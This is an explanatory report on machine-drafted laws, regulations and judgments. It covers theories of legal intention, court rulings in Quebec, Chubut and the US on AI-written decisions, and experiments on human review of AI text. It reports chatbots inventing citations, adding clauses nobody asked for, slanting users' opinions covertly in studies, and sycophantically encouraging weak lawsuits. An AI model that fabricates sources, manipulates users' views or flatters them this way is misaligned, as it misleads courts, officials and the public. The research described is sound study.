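When a legislature copies a law from another state, courts often presume that it also accepted any settled interpretation by that state's courts. A clause written by a chatbot may resemble many existing laws without coming from any one of them, so a judge may have no earlier interpretation to adopt. This can make the clause's meaning harder to settle, but it doesn't make the clause invalid.

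### "The Death of the Legal Author"

Many legal philosophers think law needs an intention behind it, which would be a problem for machine-written law. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić set out the problem and try to solve it. Their argument can be put in five steps:

1. Law is an artefact, something that people make on purpose. A text becomes law only if an authority intends it to be law.
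2. To interpret a legal text is to look for its author's intention.
3. A language model has no intentions.
4. A text written by a language model therefore can't be law, and nobody can interpret it as law.
5. But Porto Alegre's ordinance is law, and people will have to interpret it.

The fourth and fifth steps contradict each other. One way to resolve this is to rely on the intention of the person who used the chatbot. Rabanos and Spaić distinguish three intentions a lawmaker can have: to make a law at all ("type" intention), to make a law with this particular content ("token" intention), and to change how people behave ("causal" intention). A councillor who prompts a chatbot for a bill has the type and causal intentions, but he lacks the token intention for any clause the chatbot added, so a judge who looks for the intended meaning of that clause will find none. If a future system made laws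 without any prompt, there would be no human intention to rely on.

Rabanos and Spaić therefore reject the first two premises, drawing on older lines of thought. One comes from the philosophy of artefacts. People often use things for purposes their makers never had in mind, so a community could turn a text into law by using it as law. Another comes from the Swedish legal philosopher Karl Olivecrona, who thought that a command requires a personal relationship between speaker and listener, which a statute doesn't have. In his view, a statute works because a procedure has labelled it "law", and readers respond to that label whatever the author wanted.

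Third, Francesca Poggi argues that legislators share an intention to take part in a procedure and accept its result as law, but not an intention that the text should have one particular meaning. Readers assume that they share an intended meaning because it is hard to interpret a law without one.

The paper ends with a thought experiment. A tribe without formal rules finds a book of instructions, holds a meeting and decides to live by it. A member later discovers that the text came from a thousand cats walking on typewriters, while a person collected whatever made sense. He tells the tribe that it has no law. Rabanos and Spaić think he is wrong, because the tribe's use of the book as law is enough to make it law.

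He does seem to be wrong, but the story supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. The tribe met and decided to adopt the book, as deliberately as a council votes. The first premise still holds if the "authority" is the body that adopts a text, and Porto Alegre's councillors certainly intended to pass a law. The example shows that a drafter's intention is unnecessary, which ghostwriting already suggested. It would show that law needs nobody's intention only if the tribe had drifted into following the book without ever deciding to. Customary law may grow in this way, but the paper mostly doesn't discuss custom.

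The third premise is also open to doubt. The paper supports it partly with a 2023 review that found no AI system of the time to be conscious, but a system might have something like a plan that guides its writing without being conscious. This doubt matters little, because even if a language model did have intentions, they would carry no more authority than a lobbyist's, since no legal rule gives the model the power to make law.

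Rabanos and Spaić end by suggesting that whatever looks like law, and is intelligible and recognised as law, probably is law. This is too loose as a general test, because officials might apply a forged statute for years before a court found that no legislature had passed it. Rabanos and Spaić also point out that each legal system sets the conditions for making law, and whether a text meets those conditions is a better test. They accept that a system could count only texts produced by an agent with intentions. Machine drafting would then affect validity, but only because of that rule.

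### A clause that nobody asked for

Once a machine-written clause is law, a court may have to decide what it means. Suppose a state senator asks a chatbot for a bill requiring landlords to repair broken heating within 14 days. The chatbot adds an exception for "premises used for business". The senator doesn't notice it, no committee discusses it, and the bill passes. The heating later fails in a flat where the tenant works on a laptop three days a week, and the landlord cites the exception to refuse to meet the deadline.

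A textualist judge doesn't need to know who wrote a clause, because she asks how a reasonable reader would have understood its words when the legislature enacted them. "Used for business" could cover any paid work, but in a law about homes most readers would probably think of a shop or workshop. She might also check how other housing laws use the phrase. Two textualists could still disagree about the answer.

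An intentionalist judge asks what the legislature meant, which is harder to establish. The committee reports and debates don't mention the exception. The bill's general purpose of keeping tenants warm favours the tenant, but every exception limits the purpose of its law. The senator could testify that she never wanted an exception, but courts usually give little weight to what a legislator says after the vote, because her colleagues didn't vote on it. Her prompt is better evidence, since she wrote it before any dispute. It would show what she wanted from the bill, but the other members never saw it, and it doesn't mention business premises.

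The tenant might argue that the exception means nothing because nobody meant anything by it. Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash, two legal scholars whom Rabanos and Spaić discuss, hold that a text has no meaning unless someone intended one. Taken literally, this view might leave the exception with no effect. But it would also threaten every clause that legislators never read in a long human-written bill, and courts apply such clauses all the time.

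The philosopher Joseph Raz gives intentionalists a better answer. Legislators who vote for a bill intend to make its text law, and they can do so without having read every line. They can leave its meaning to the normal conventions for reading statutes. This makes the clause valid, but it doesn't help the judge choose between "any paid work" and "a shop or workshop". She has to rely on the words, their context and the purpose of the law, which is roughly what a textualist would use.

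Rabanos and Spaić would say that the judge chooses among the possible meanings and that this choice gives the clause its legal content. That may describe what judges do, but it gives her no basis for choosing one meaning over another. The tenant would probably win under either approach, though less certainly than if someone had noticed the clause and asked what it was for.

### When the reasons are part of what makes a rule valid

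A legislature usually doesn't have to explain a statute, but a US agency has to explain a regulation. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had withdrawn a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts, because most manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the withdrawal, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

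Under the test from that case, a rule is "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to come from expertise. Ascher (2026) applies the test to the US Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. He thinks machine-written rules may be especially likely to contain these errors.

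A court could therefore set aside a sensible rule because its preamble relies on a study that doesn't exist, without having to find out whether a chatbot or an official invented the study. The agency could then usually reissue the rule with real evidence.

It is less clear what happens if the generated explanation is sound but no official thought it through. Agencies must consider the relevant factors and respond to public comments, and they may not fully prejudge important questions. Ascher argues that an agency can't meet these duties by proofreading a language model's output and must independently confirm the reasoning. He points out that courts have long insisted that the agency, not the computer, bear final responsibility for a policy. But he calls the arguments against rubber-stamping "untested".

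It would be hard to prove how officials reached a decision, because US courts since *United States v. Morgan* (1941) have generally refused to question them about it and look instead at the explanation the agency published. Courts make exceptions where there is strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), for example, the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived it. A leaked email showing that officials settled on a rule and then asked a chatbot to justify it might support a similar challenge. Without such evidence, a court could reach the same result whether the official who published the preamble had been careful or careless.

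The closest decided case concerned grants, not a regulation. In 2025 two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, gave ChatGPT descriptions of National Endowment for the Humanities grants. They asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. It also flagged a study of the plastics industry, giving only "#DEI" as the explanation. DOGE used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants, according to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026).

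In May 2026 a federal court ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations violated the rights to free speech and equal protection. The government had argued that ChatGPT's answers merely provided "context". The court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

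The cancellations would also have been unlawful if an employee had sorted the grants by hand using the same criterion. ChatGPT mattered mainly because the prompts and answers were unusually clear evidence of the government's motives. The ruling also uses the idea of adoption to hold officials responsible. If a vote or signature gives a machine's words the same force as an official's own, the official can't disown them when they turn out to be unlawful.

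### Judges have to decide for themselves

A bill can become law even if legislators voted for it without reading it. A judge must consider the case personally, though law clerks may help with the writing. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2013 that a judge may copy large parts of one side's submissions into a judgment, as long as the judge considered the issues.

A Quebec case depended on whether an arbitrator had done so. A care home, the Centre de Santé Osman, claimed $1,225,000 from a health agency for places it had offered that the agency had not filled. Their agreement allowed 90 days to file a dispute, but the home's association had waited almost three years. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, upheld the deadline. Gluckstein's *An Algorithm Is Not An Arbitrator* reports that the home's lawyers looked up the three court decisions he cited in his analysis, and each citation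 led to a different case from the one he named.

The parties couldn't appeal, and a Quebec court can annul an arbitrator's award only on a few narrow grounds, which don't include a mistake of law. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court nevertheless annulled the award in 2026 because he found that the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had delegated his decision to an AI tool. The parties had chosen Jeanniot from a list of ten people and were entitled to have him decide. Taylor Wessing's *Quebec Cour supérieure hebt Schiedsspruch wegen halluzinierender KI auf* (2026) explains that they were also entitled to his personal reasons.

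The invented sources therefore counted as evidence about who had decided the case. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* reports that they were the only authorities behind the arbitrator's own legal analysis. Sheehan held that writing the reasons is part of deciding, because the writer has to reflect on the sources. This answers the objection that Jeanniot may have made up his mind by reading the agreement and only then asked a chatbot for support. Sheehan did not think every use of AI should annul an award. A court should consider the kind of breach, how badly it damaged the procedure and whether it affected the result, so an award with a false citation on a side issue might survive.

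An Argentine court, by contrast, annulled a conviction because of a chatbot's part in the judgment. In June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri, in the province of Chubut, sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison for robbery. Richeri's judgment contained a leftover line from a chatbot, "Here is point IV reedited, without citations and ready to copy and paste", according to the AI Incident Database's *Report 6718* (2025). That October the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, the local criminal appeals court, ordered a new trial because its judges could not tell how much of the reasoning was Richeri's. Payalef's lawyer had appealed, but the court raised this point on its own initiative.

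The prosecutors challenged the annulment, and the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court held that courts review the reasons a judge states, not the private thinking behind them. It said that a judge's deliberation is secret and that he doesn't have to list the tools he used. Chubut has binding rules on judges' use of AI, which require real human control and the removal of personal data. But breaking them annuls a judgment only if the breach substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The court sent the case back to a new panel to consider the defence's original objections, without deciding whether the conviction was sound.

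In August 2026, a criminal appeals court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, reasoned similarly about an appeal in which a lawyer had left fragments of a chatbot conversation. The court held that using AI was not in itself a ground for nullity, and that the consequences depended on the quality of the lawyer's arguments and on whether anyone had suffered harm, according to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026).

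In a sexual offences case in Colombia, the defence found a draft judgment in the digital file that assessed the evidence and imposed 18 years in prison, although the hearing had not finished. The draft showed signs of AI use. The Supreme Court ruled that the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial needed protection, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. If a clerk had drafted the conviction before the closing arguments, it would have raised the same suspicion that the judge had already decided.

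The Quebec and Chubut rulings conflict less than they first appear to. Jeanniot's stated reasons rested on sources that didn't exist, so they might have failed in Chubut too. The appeals court in Esquel accepted that Richeri's judgment could look properly reasoned, but objected that nobody could check where the reasoning came from. The two approaches would differ most over a judgment with real citations and coherent reasons that the judge had signed without reading. Chubut's highest court requires the decision to be the judge's own, but its rule on secrecy leaves a defendant almost no way to show that it wasn't.

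Administrative Law Matters reads the Quebec ruling as allowing a court to require a decision-maker to explain how he used AI and hand over his prompts when his decision contains invented sources or other signs of AI. This would give the parties a way to find out who decided their case, but it would somewhat reduce the privacy in which judges test ideas and change their minds. It would work only if the text contained a visible mistake, such as Richeri's leftover line, which a judge could delete without reading the rest of the text.

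## What do human reviewers notice in machine-written text, and what do they miss?

A leftover line from a chatbot is easy for a reviewer to see. Other defects look like ordinary text, and finding them depends on what the reviewer knows and thinks to ask. Suppose a county commissioner asks a chatbot for an ordinance to help people repair their houses after floods, and it writes this invented clause:

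> Under section 12 of the River Counties Relief Act, the county shall pay any homeowner named on the deed of a flooded house up to $10,000 for repairs, in the order applications arrive.

### Three defects in one clause

The River Counties Relief Act does not exist. Citing it is a lookup error, which anyone can find by searching a database of statutes. The search takes about a minute, gives a clear answer and requires no knowledge of floods. The invented court cases in lawyers' briefs are lookup errors too.

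It takes expertise to notice that the phrase "named on the deed" excludes families who inherited a house and never transferred it into their own names. Rereading the clause doesn't help because it doesn't mention these families, and no database lists the people a definition leaves out. An official who has run a flood programme would probably think of them at once. The faulty definitions of "state" that lawyers have found in machine-written bills for Congress also take expertise to find.

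A county may reasonably pay people "in the order in which applications arrive," so the phrase isn't an error. But if the money runs out, it will have gone to those who had their paperwork ready rather than those with the worst damage or the lowest incomes. The commissioner might have preferred a different order, but nobody asked her. A reviewer looking for mistakes will miss this hidden choice. To catch it, the reviewer has to ask what else the phrase could have said and whether the commissioner wanted this version.

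### Recognising machine-written text

Most experiments on human readers test the simpler skill of telling whether a machine wrote a text. In three studies that Suvanto and colleagues cite, readers were right 50 to 55 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. In a fourth, by Richter and Larsson, people correctly identified 67 per cent of human-written texts but as few as 32 per cent of machine-written ones. At worst, then, they called about a third of each kind machine-written. Weiss's volunteers did no better at picking out fake comments about Medicaid.

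Some readers look for the wrong clues. In the experiment in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, people who got no feedback on their answers were more accurate if they believed AI writes grammatically correct text. Someone who expects a machine to make grammatical mistakes will take a clean text for a human one. The paper reports no consistent link between people's attitudes to AI and their accuracy.

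Experience with chatbots seems to matter much more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge newspaper- and magazine-style articles. Journalists had written half, and language models had written the other half from the same headlines. The four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing flagged 57 per cent of the machine-written articles, but also about 52 per cent of the human ones, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who often used chatbots to write or edit caught 93 per cent of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the human ones.

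These five went on to judge 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. The vote stayed accurate even when the researchers had a model paraphrase its articles or make them sound more human.

Individual readers were less reliable than the vote. One of the five caught only 17 per cent of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model, and none of those written to sound human. In a ministry, usually only one person reads a memo. The five also weren't a random sample of frequent users. After one scored almost perfectly, Russell and colleagues recruited four more with similar backgrounds.

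The frequent users looked for words that chatbots use often, such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions. The inexperienced readers distrusted unusual words and a neutral tone. Official prose is often neutral and formulaic on purpose, so inexperienced readers would probably suspect many regulations that people wrote. Even the frequent users might do worse than they did with magazine articles.

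All the articles came from 2024 models. Newer work suggests that software may now be good at the same task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading language models, when asked to identify who wrote a document, rarely mistake a fully human one for AI. The models classified the source of the prose and the source of the ideas separately, and their accuracy on both questions together had a correlation of 0.94 with their general ability. Russell and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, and neither detected more than 20 per cent of the AI articles written to sound human.

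A reviewer would not learn what is wrong with the flood clause just from knowing that a machine wrote it. She might become suspicious and look up the Relief Act, but she would still need the same expertise to think of the inherited houses.

### Emails to state legislators

Officials reading their mail have no particular reason to wonder whether a machine wrote it. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested how officials respond to machine-written letters when nobody has told them to look for any. Student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and the researchers used these to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators, assuming that a busy office would not answer an obviously robotic letter.

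Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that legislators answered letters written by GPT-3 only about two percentage points less often than letters written by students. The response rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy. GPT-3's letters received slightly more replies on education, though this could be chance, and their response rate was about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

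A few letters were recognizable as machine-written. One began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter", and at least one legislator noticed the mismatch between the name and "father".

Reply rates only indirectly measure whether staff believed the letters. An office that sends everyone a standard answer will reply to both kinds of letter equally often, even if its staff doubt some of them. A reply also doesn't show that the letter influenced anyone. The students were assigned to write on both sides of each issue, so the experiment shows that GPT-3 could imitate students writing as constituents.

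Kreps and Kriner advised legislators' staff to be wary of letters without details about the district or state. That advice was useful against GPT-3, but anyone can now ask a chatbot to include local details, such as the name of a high school.

### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias can affect even people who know that a machine produced something. They may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A reviewer of the flood clause does the first if she trusts the reference to the Relief Act, and the second if she never thinks about inherited houses because the draft doesn't mention them.

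The evidence about serving officials mostly concerns tools older than chatbots. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews much of it. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detain more people than the software's recommendations would. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors in a tool that scores the risk of neglect and abuse.

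Officials therefore sometimes obey machines and sometimes reject their good advice, and an experiment with future army officers found the same. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9 per cent of trials, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' lower rate may be due to their training or to how West Point selects them. The experiment didn't test whether people notice an AI's omissions, which are a greater danger in a draft law than wrong advice.

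Reviewers are also less likely to correct an error when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Correcting "named on the deed" takes a lot of extra work, because someone has to find out how families in the county hold property and then write a better definition.

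### Law students and default judgments

The most detailed trial of AI-assisted legal review concerns debt collection. If a defendant never answers a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the court for a default judgment. Only 6 per cent of defendants in debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County respond, so court staff are usually the only people who might find a fault in the papers. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

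Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4 per cent, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. In 10 per cent the court should have awarded less money, and in 32 per cent it should have made the plaintiff correct the papers first. The court made these errors without AI assistance, so a fair test of AI has to use the existing rate of human error as its baseline.

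The researchers then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to build an assistant that checks whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passage in the file that supports its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

| Requirement | Students alone (% correct) | AI alone (% correct) | Students with AI (% correct) |
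|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date is proven and recent enough | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt is proven | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Debtor's address is proven | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Every later owner of the debt is proven | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Debtor agreed to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Someone with knowledge of the records swore to them | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Plaintiff asks for no more than in the complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 |

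On average, the assistant raised the students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by about a quarter. Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that students working alone had got right. In six of the seven rows, students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone. This suggests that the students added something, but Worledge and colleagues could not rule out chance.

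The assistant helped most on the first three requirements in the table, where students had to search many pages for a date, a sum or an address. Its quotation let them look up the detail directly. Tracing who had owned the debt takes more reasoning, and on that requirement students found only half of the defects with or without the assistant, though there were only six to find.

Earlier trials with older models had found gains in speed but not in quality. Worledge and colleagues cite one by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in which 59 law students did drafting assignments. Those with access to GPT-4 finished much faster, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all. In another, Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting saved 30 per cent of their time without a measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.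 This is discouraging for legislators who read a chatbot's summary instead of the bill.

### Drafts that change their writers' minds

A reviewer can find a hidden choice only if she remembers what she wanted, and working with a chatbot may change what she wants. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

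People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were twice as likely to argue that social media is good for society as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of the assisted group said it was good, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. An assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

Laziness explains only part of this. The effect on the posts was largest among people who finished quickly, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on about five sentences. On average, participants with an assistant wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any of its words. Few noticed the slant; only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30 per cent of those who disagreed said its suggestions were unbalanced.

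Some of the same researchers later tested whether a warning helps. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and involving 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised tests in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of them. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the suggested position than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on a third group.

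In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. Some learned of the bias before writing and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

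The researchers measured opinions only soon after the writing, so how long the shift lasts is unclear. They had also told the models to take a side, and an ordinary chatbot's slant is likely to be weaker. But far fewer people have an opinion on the order in which a county should pay flood grants than on the death penalty, and a commissioner who has none may easily adopt the one in her draft.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers a reason why people fail to notice AI's influence on their writing. Interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions showed that reading and judging AI suggestions took over from thinking up ideas. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the final text. An official who approves a chatbot's draft can claim full control for the same reason.

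Editing may not correct AI's distortions even when people see them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about political issues with and without AI. A separate group of 11,091 readers judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs were AI-assisted. With AI, the writers seemed more opinionated, more competent, more positive and more socially privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted version, even after the researchers had made them aware of the changes. A constituent might send her representative an angrier letter than she meant to because it sounds better.

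### How close do the experiments come to official review?

Many of these results come from models that are now old. Kreps and Kriner used GPT-3, as did Jakesch and colleagues. Williams-Ceci's results appeared in 2026 but come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Findings about people's reluctance to make an effort should last longer than findings about how to recognise machine writing, which may date quickly because word choice differs from one model to the next. The 2026 work by Röttger and colleagues shows no sign that AI's influence on its users has faded.

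The participants may review text better or worse than officials would. A lawyer who has drafted tax bills for ten years knows far more than a law student with 80 minutes of training, and she has her reputation to protect. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that automation bias seems to vary with how accountable people are. But participants know they are taking part in a test, and many of them have to answer an explicit question about each text. An official may have forty pages to read before another meeting and no particular reason to be suspicious.

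Experiments also give reviewers many defects to find. Half of the articles in the study by Russell and colleagues were machine-written, so readers had good reason to stay alert. A clerk who has checked 200 sound citations in a row may look less carefully at the next one.

Experiments usually test one reader at a time, while an official document goes through several people. Several reviewers can catch more errors than one because each knows different things, but they can catch fewer if everyone relies on someone else to check, as LoDuca relied on Schwartz in *Mata*.

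None of these experiments gave legislative staff or agency lawyers a machine-written bill with planted defects and counted how many they found. A future experiment could do this with clauses like those in the flood ordinance, scoring the three defects separately. Based on the current evidence, reviewers would probably catch many of the lookup errors if they had time to check, but fewer of the faulty definitions. They might not mention the hidden choices unless told to ask about alternatives.

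### Can human oversight make things worse?

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms if a person oversees the result. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents of this kind. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word.

The first step of his argument is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. They misjudge when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations of its output can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Governments also tend to buy an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it.

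Second, the promise of oversight makes a bad tool acceptable. An agency that could not defend an algorithm on its merits can point to the person who checks it. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the managers who bought the tool or the company that sold it. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

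Green's clearest example of muddled oversight is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer score of a defendant's risk of reoffending at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so it is useless if it isn't allowed to change any.

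Green was writing before ChatGPT, mostly about tools that produce a score or a match. A risk score of 7 gives a judge very little to check. A reviewer can inspect a draft ordinance word by word and look up the Relief Act, so in this respect Green's first step is weaker for documents. But a draft also contains many more decisions than a score, and a reviewer who corrects several small mistakes may feel that she has dealt with them all.

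The main reply to Green is that oversight fails when reviewers are rushed, untrained or powerless, and that better conditions produce better results. The Los Angeles study gives this some support. The court had rejected none of the requests for default judgment in a random sample, although six had defects that should have led to rejection. Law students working without AI rejected 73 per cent of the requests with such defects. They had training, a checklist and more than twice as much time as the court's staff. But they also rejected 18 per cent of the requests without such defects. Since nobody randomly assigned reviewers to the court or the classroom, it is hard to say which advantage mattered.

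The authority to overrule a machine seems to achieve less on its own. Judges can already overrule risk scores, and Green presents evidence that they often use this power badly.

Green accepts that better design could help, but calls the possible improvement an open question. One promising method is to make people reach a preliminary decision before they see the machine's answer. Naaman does something similar, turning to AI only after he has written down his thoughts. The commissioner could do this by noting who should get flood money, and in what order, before she opens the chatbot. If she had written "worst damage first", she would notice that the draft used a different order. But she wouldn't think of the inherited houses if she had never heard of the problem, so she would still need the official who has run a flood programme.

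Green proposes requiring agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. An agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. He has in mind evidence like the trial with the law students, though it would need to test the agency's own staff under their usual deadlines. The House's rule that staff may not use AI to finalise legislation would not meet this requirement, because nobody has measured what staff find when they review a chatbot's draft.

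## What happens to review when writing costs almost nothing?

Language models save much more time in writing a document than in checking it. ChatGPT drafted Porto Alegre's law on stolen water meters, including its 30-day deadline for replacing them, in about 15 seconds. Someone would still have had to ask the water department whether the city could replace a meter that quickly, and wait for an answer.

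In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of submissions, many of them machine-written, and temporarily stopped taking them. Shah and Levy point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) that US federal courts can't do the same. They have to deal with the cases people bring, and only Congress can create more judgeships.

### An office with 100 hours a week

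Suppose an office has 100 hours a week to review drafts. It receives 25 drafts a week, each with one defect, and spends four hours on each draft. Its reviewers catch 90 per cent of the defects, so an average of 2.5 a week get through.

Then the people who write the drafts start using a chatbot, and the office receives 50 a week. Reviewers now have two hours for each draft and catch only 70 per cent of the defects. The number that get through each week is

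drafts × defects per draft × share missed = 50 × 1 × 0.3 = 15

The number of drafts has doubled and reviewers now miss three times as large a share of the defects, so six times as many get through.

It would help if the chatbot made fewer mistakes than people do, but the office would get back to 2.5 missed defects a week only if no more than one draft in six contained a defect. Doubling the staff would restore the four hours per draft, but five defects a week would still get through. If the office kept reviewing 25 drafts a week and let the others wait, it would have a ten-week backlog after ten weeks.

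A real office might do better than this by spending most of its time on the riskiest drafts. It would first have to identify them, though, and a chatbot's drafts tend to look equally finished.

### More plaintiffs without lawyers

The best evidence of rising volume comes from the US federal courts, which record who has a lawyer. In *The New Pro Se*, Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33 per cent of cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and in 16.94 per cent afterwards. The share reached 22.3 per cent in the last quarter of the data.

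The average number of cases filed without a lawyer rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter. Cases brought by lawyers fell by only about 3 per cent, so most of the new plaintiffs probably would not otherwise have hired one. The share of cases filed without a lawyer had been almost flat for years. After ChatGPT came out, it climbed by about three percentage points a year rather than jumping at once, as one might expect if people gradually learned what a chatbot could do. The share rose from 28.2 to 35.6 per cent in civil rights cases but barely rose in intellectual property cases, where a plaintiff needs more specialised knowledge.

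Cohen-Sasson analysed 12,842 complaints from civil rights and "other statutory" cases to see whether chatbots had written any of them. Each complaint's score combined three features more common in machine-written text: even sentence lengths, words that chatbots favour and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier share of high scorers from the later share. The difference was 13.9 percentage points for free-form complaints and 4.3 for those on standard court forms, which leave less room for prose.

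The flagged free-form complaints looked more professional but did worse in court:

| Free-form complaints filed after ChatGPT's release | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff not seen before in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered, among finished cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |
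| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last row shows very little, because only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment and the plaintiff won about three of them. The gap in dismissals is based on more than 2,300 finished cases and is unlikely to be due to chance.

One explanation for the gap is that federal judges ask whether a complaint describes facts that plausibly add up to a legal wrong. A chatbot can easily add citations, but the account of what happened at work has to come from the plaintiff. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases. Cohen-Sasson suggests that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, encourages some of these. A chatbot may help someone write up a claim that a lawyer might have called hopeless.

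### Did AI cause the rise?

These figures can't prove that AI brought more people to court. ChatGPT became available everywhere in the country at once, so there are no similar courts without it to compare against, and other changes after 2022 could also have contributed. Cohen-Sasson calls the design "descriptive and associational".

The comparison of dismissals has further problems. Cohen-Sasson did not observe whether anyone used AI. Among the finished free-form cases, 17.5 per cent of complaints were above the threshold, compared with the net increase of 13.9 percentage points, so perhaps one flagged complaint in five would have been flagged even before chatbots existed. The flagged complaints also tend to be newer, because their share rose over time. A new case appears among the finished ones only if it ended quickly, and cases that end quickly often end in dismissal. Part of the gap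 may therefore come from when people filed rather than how they wrote.

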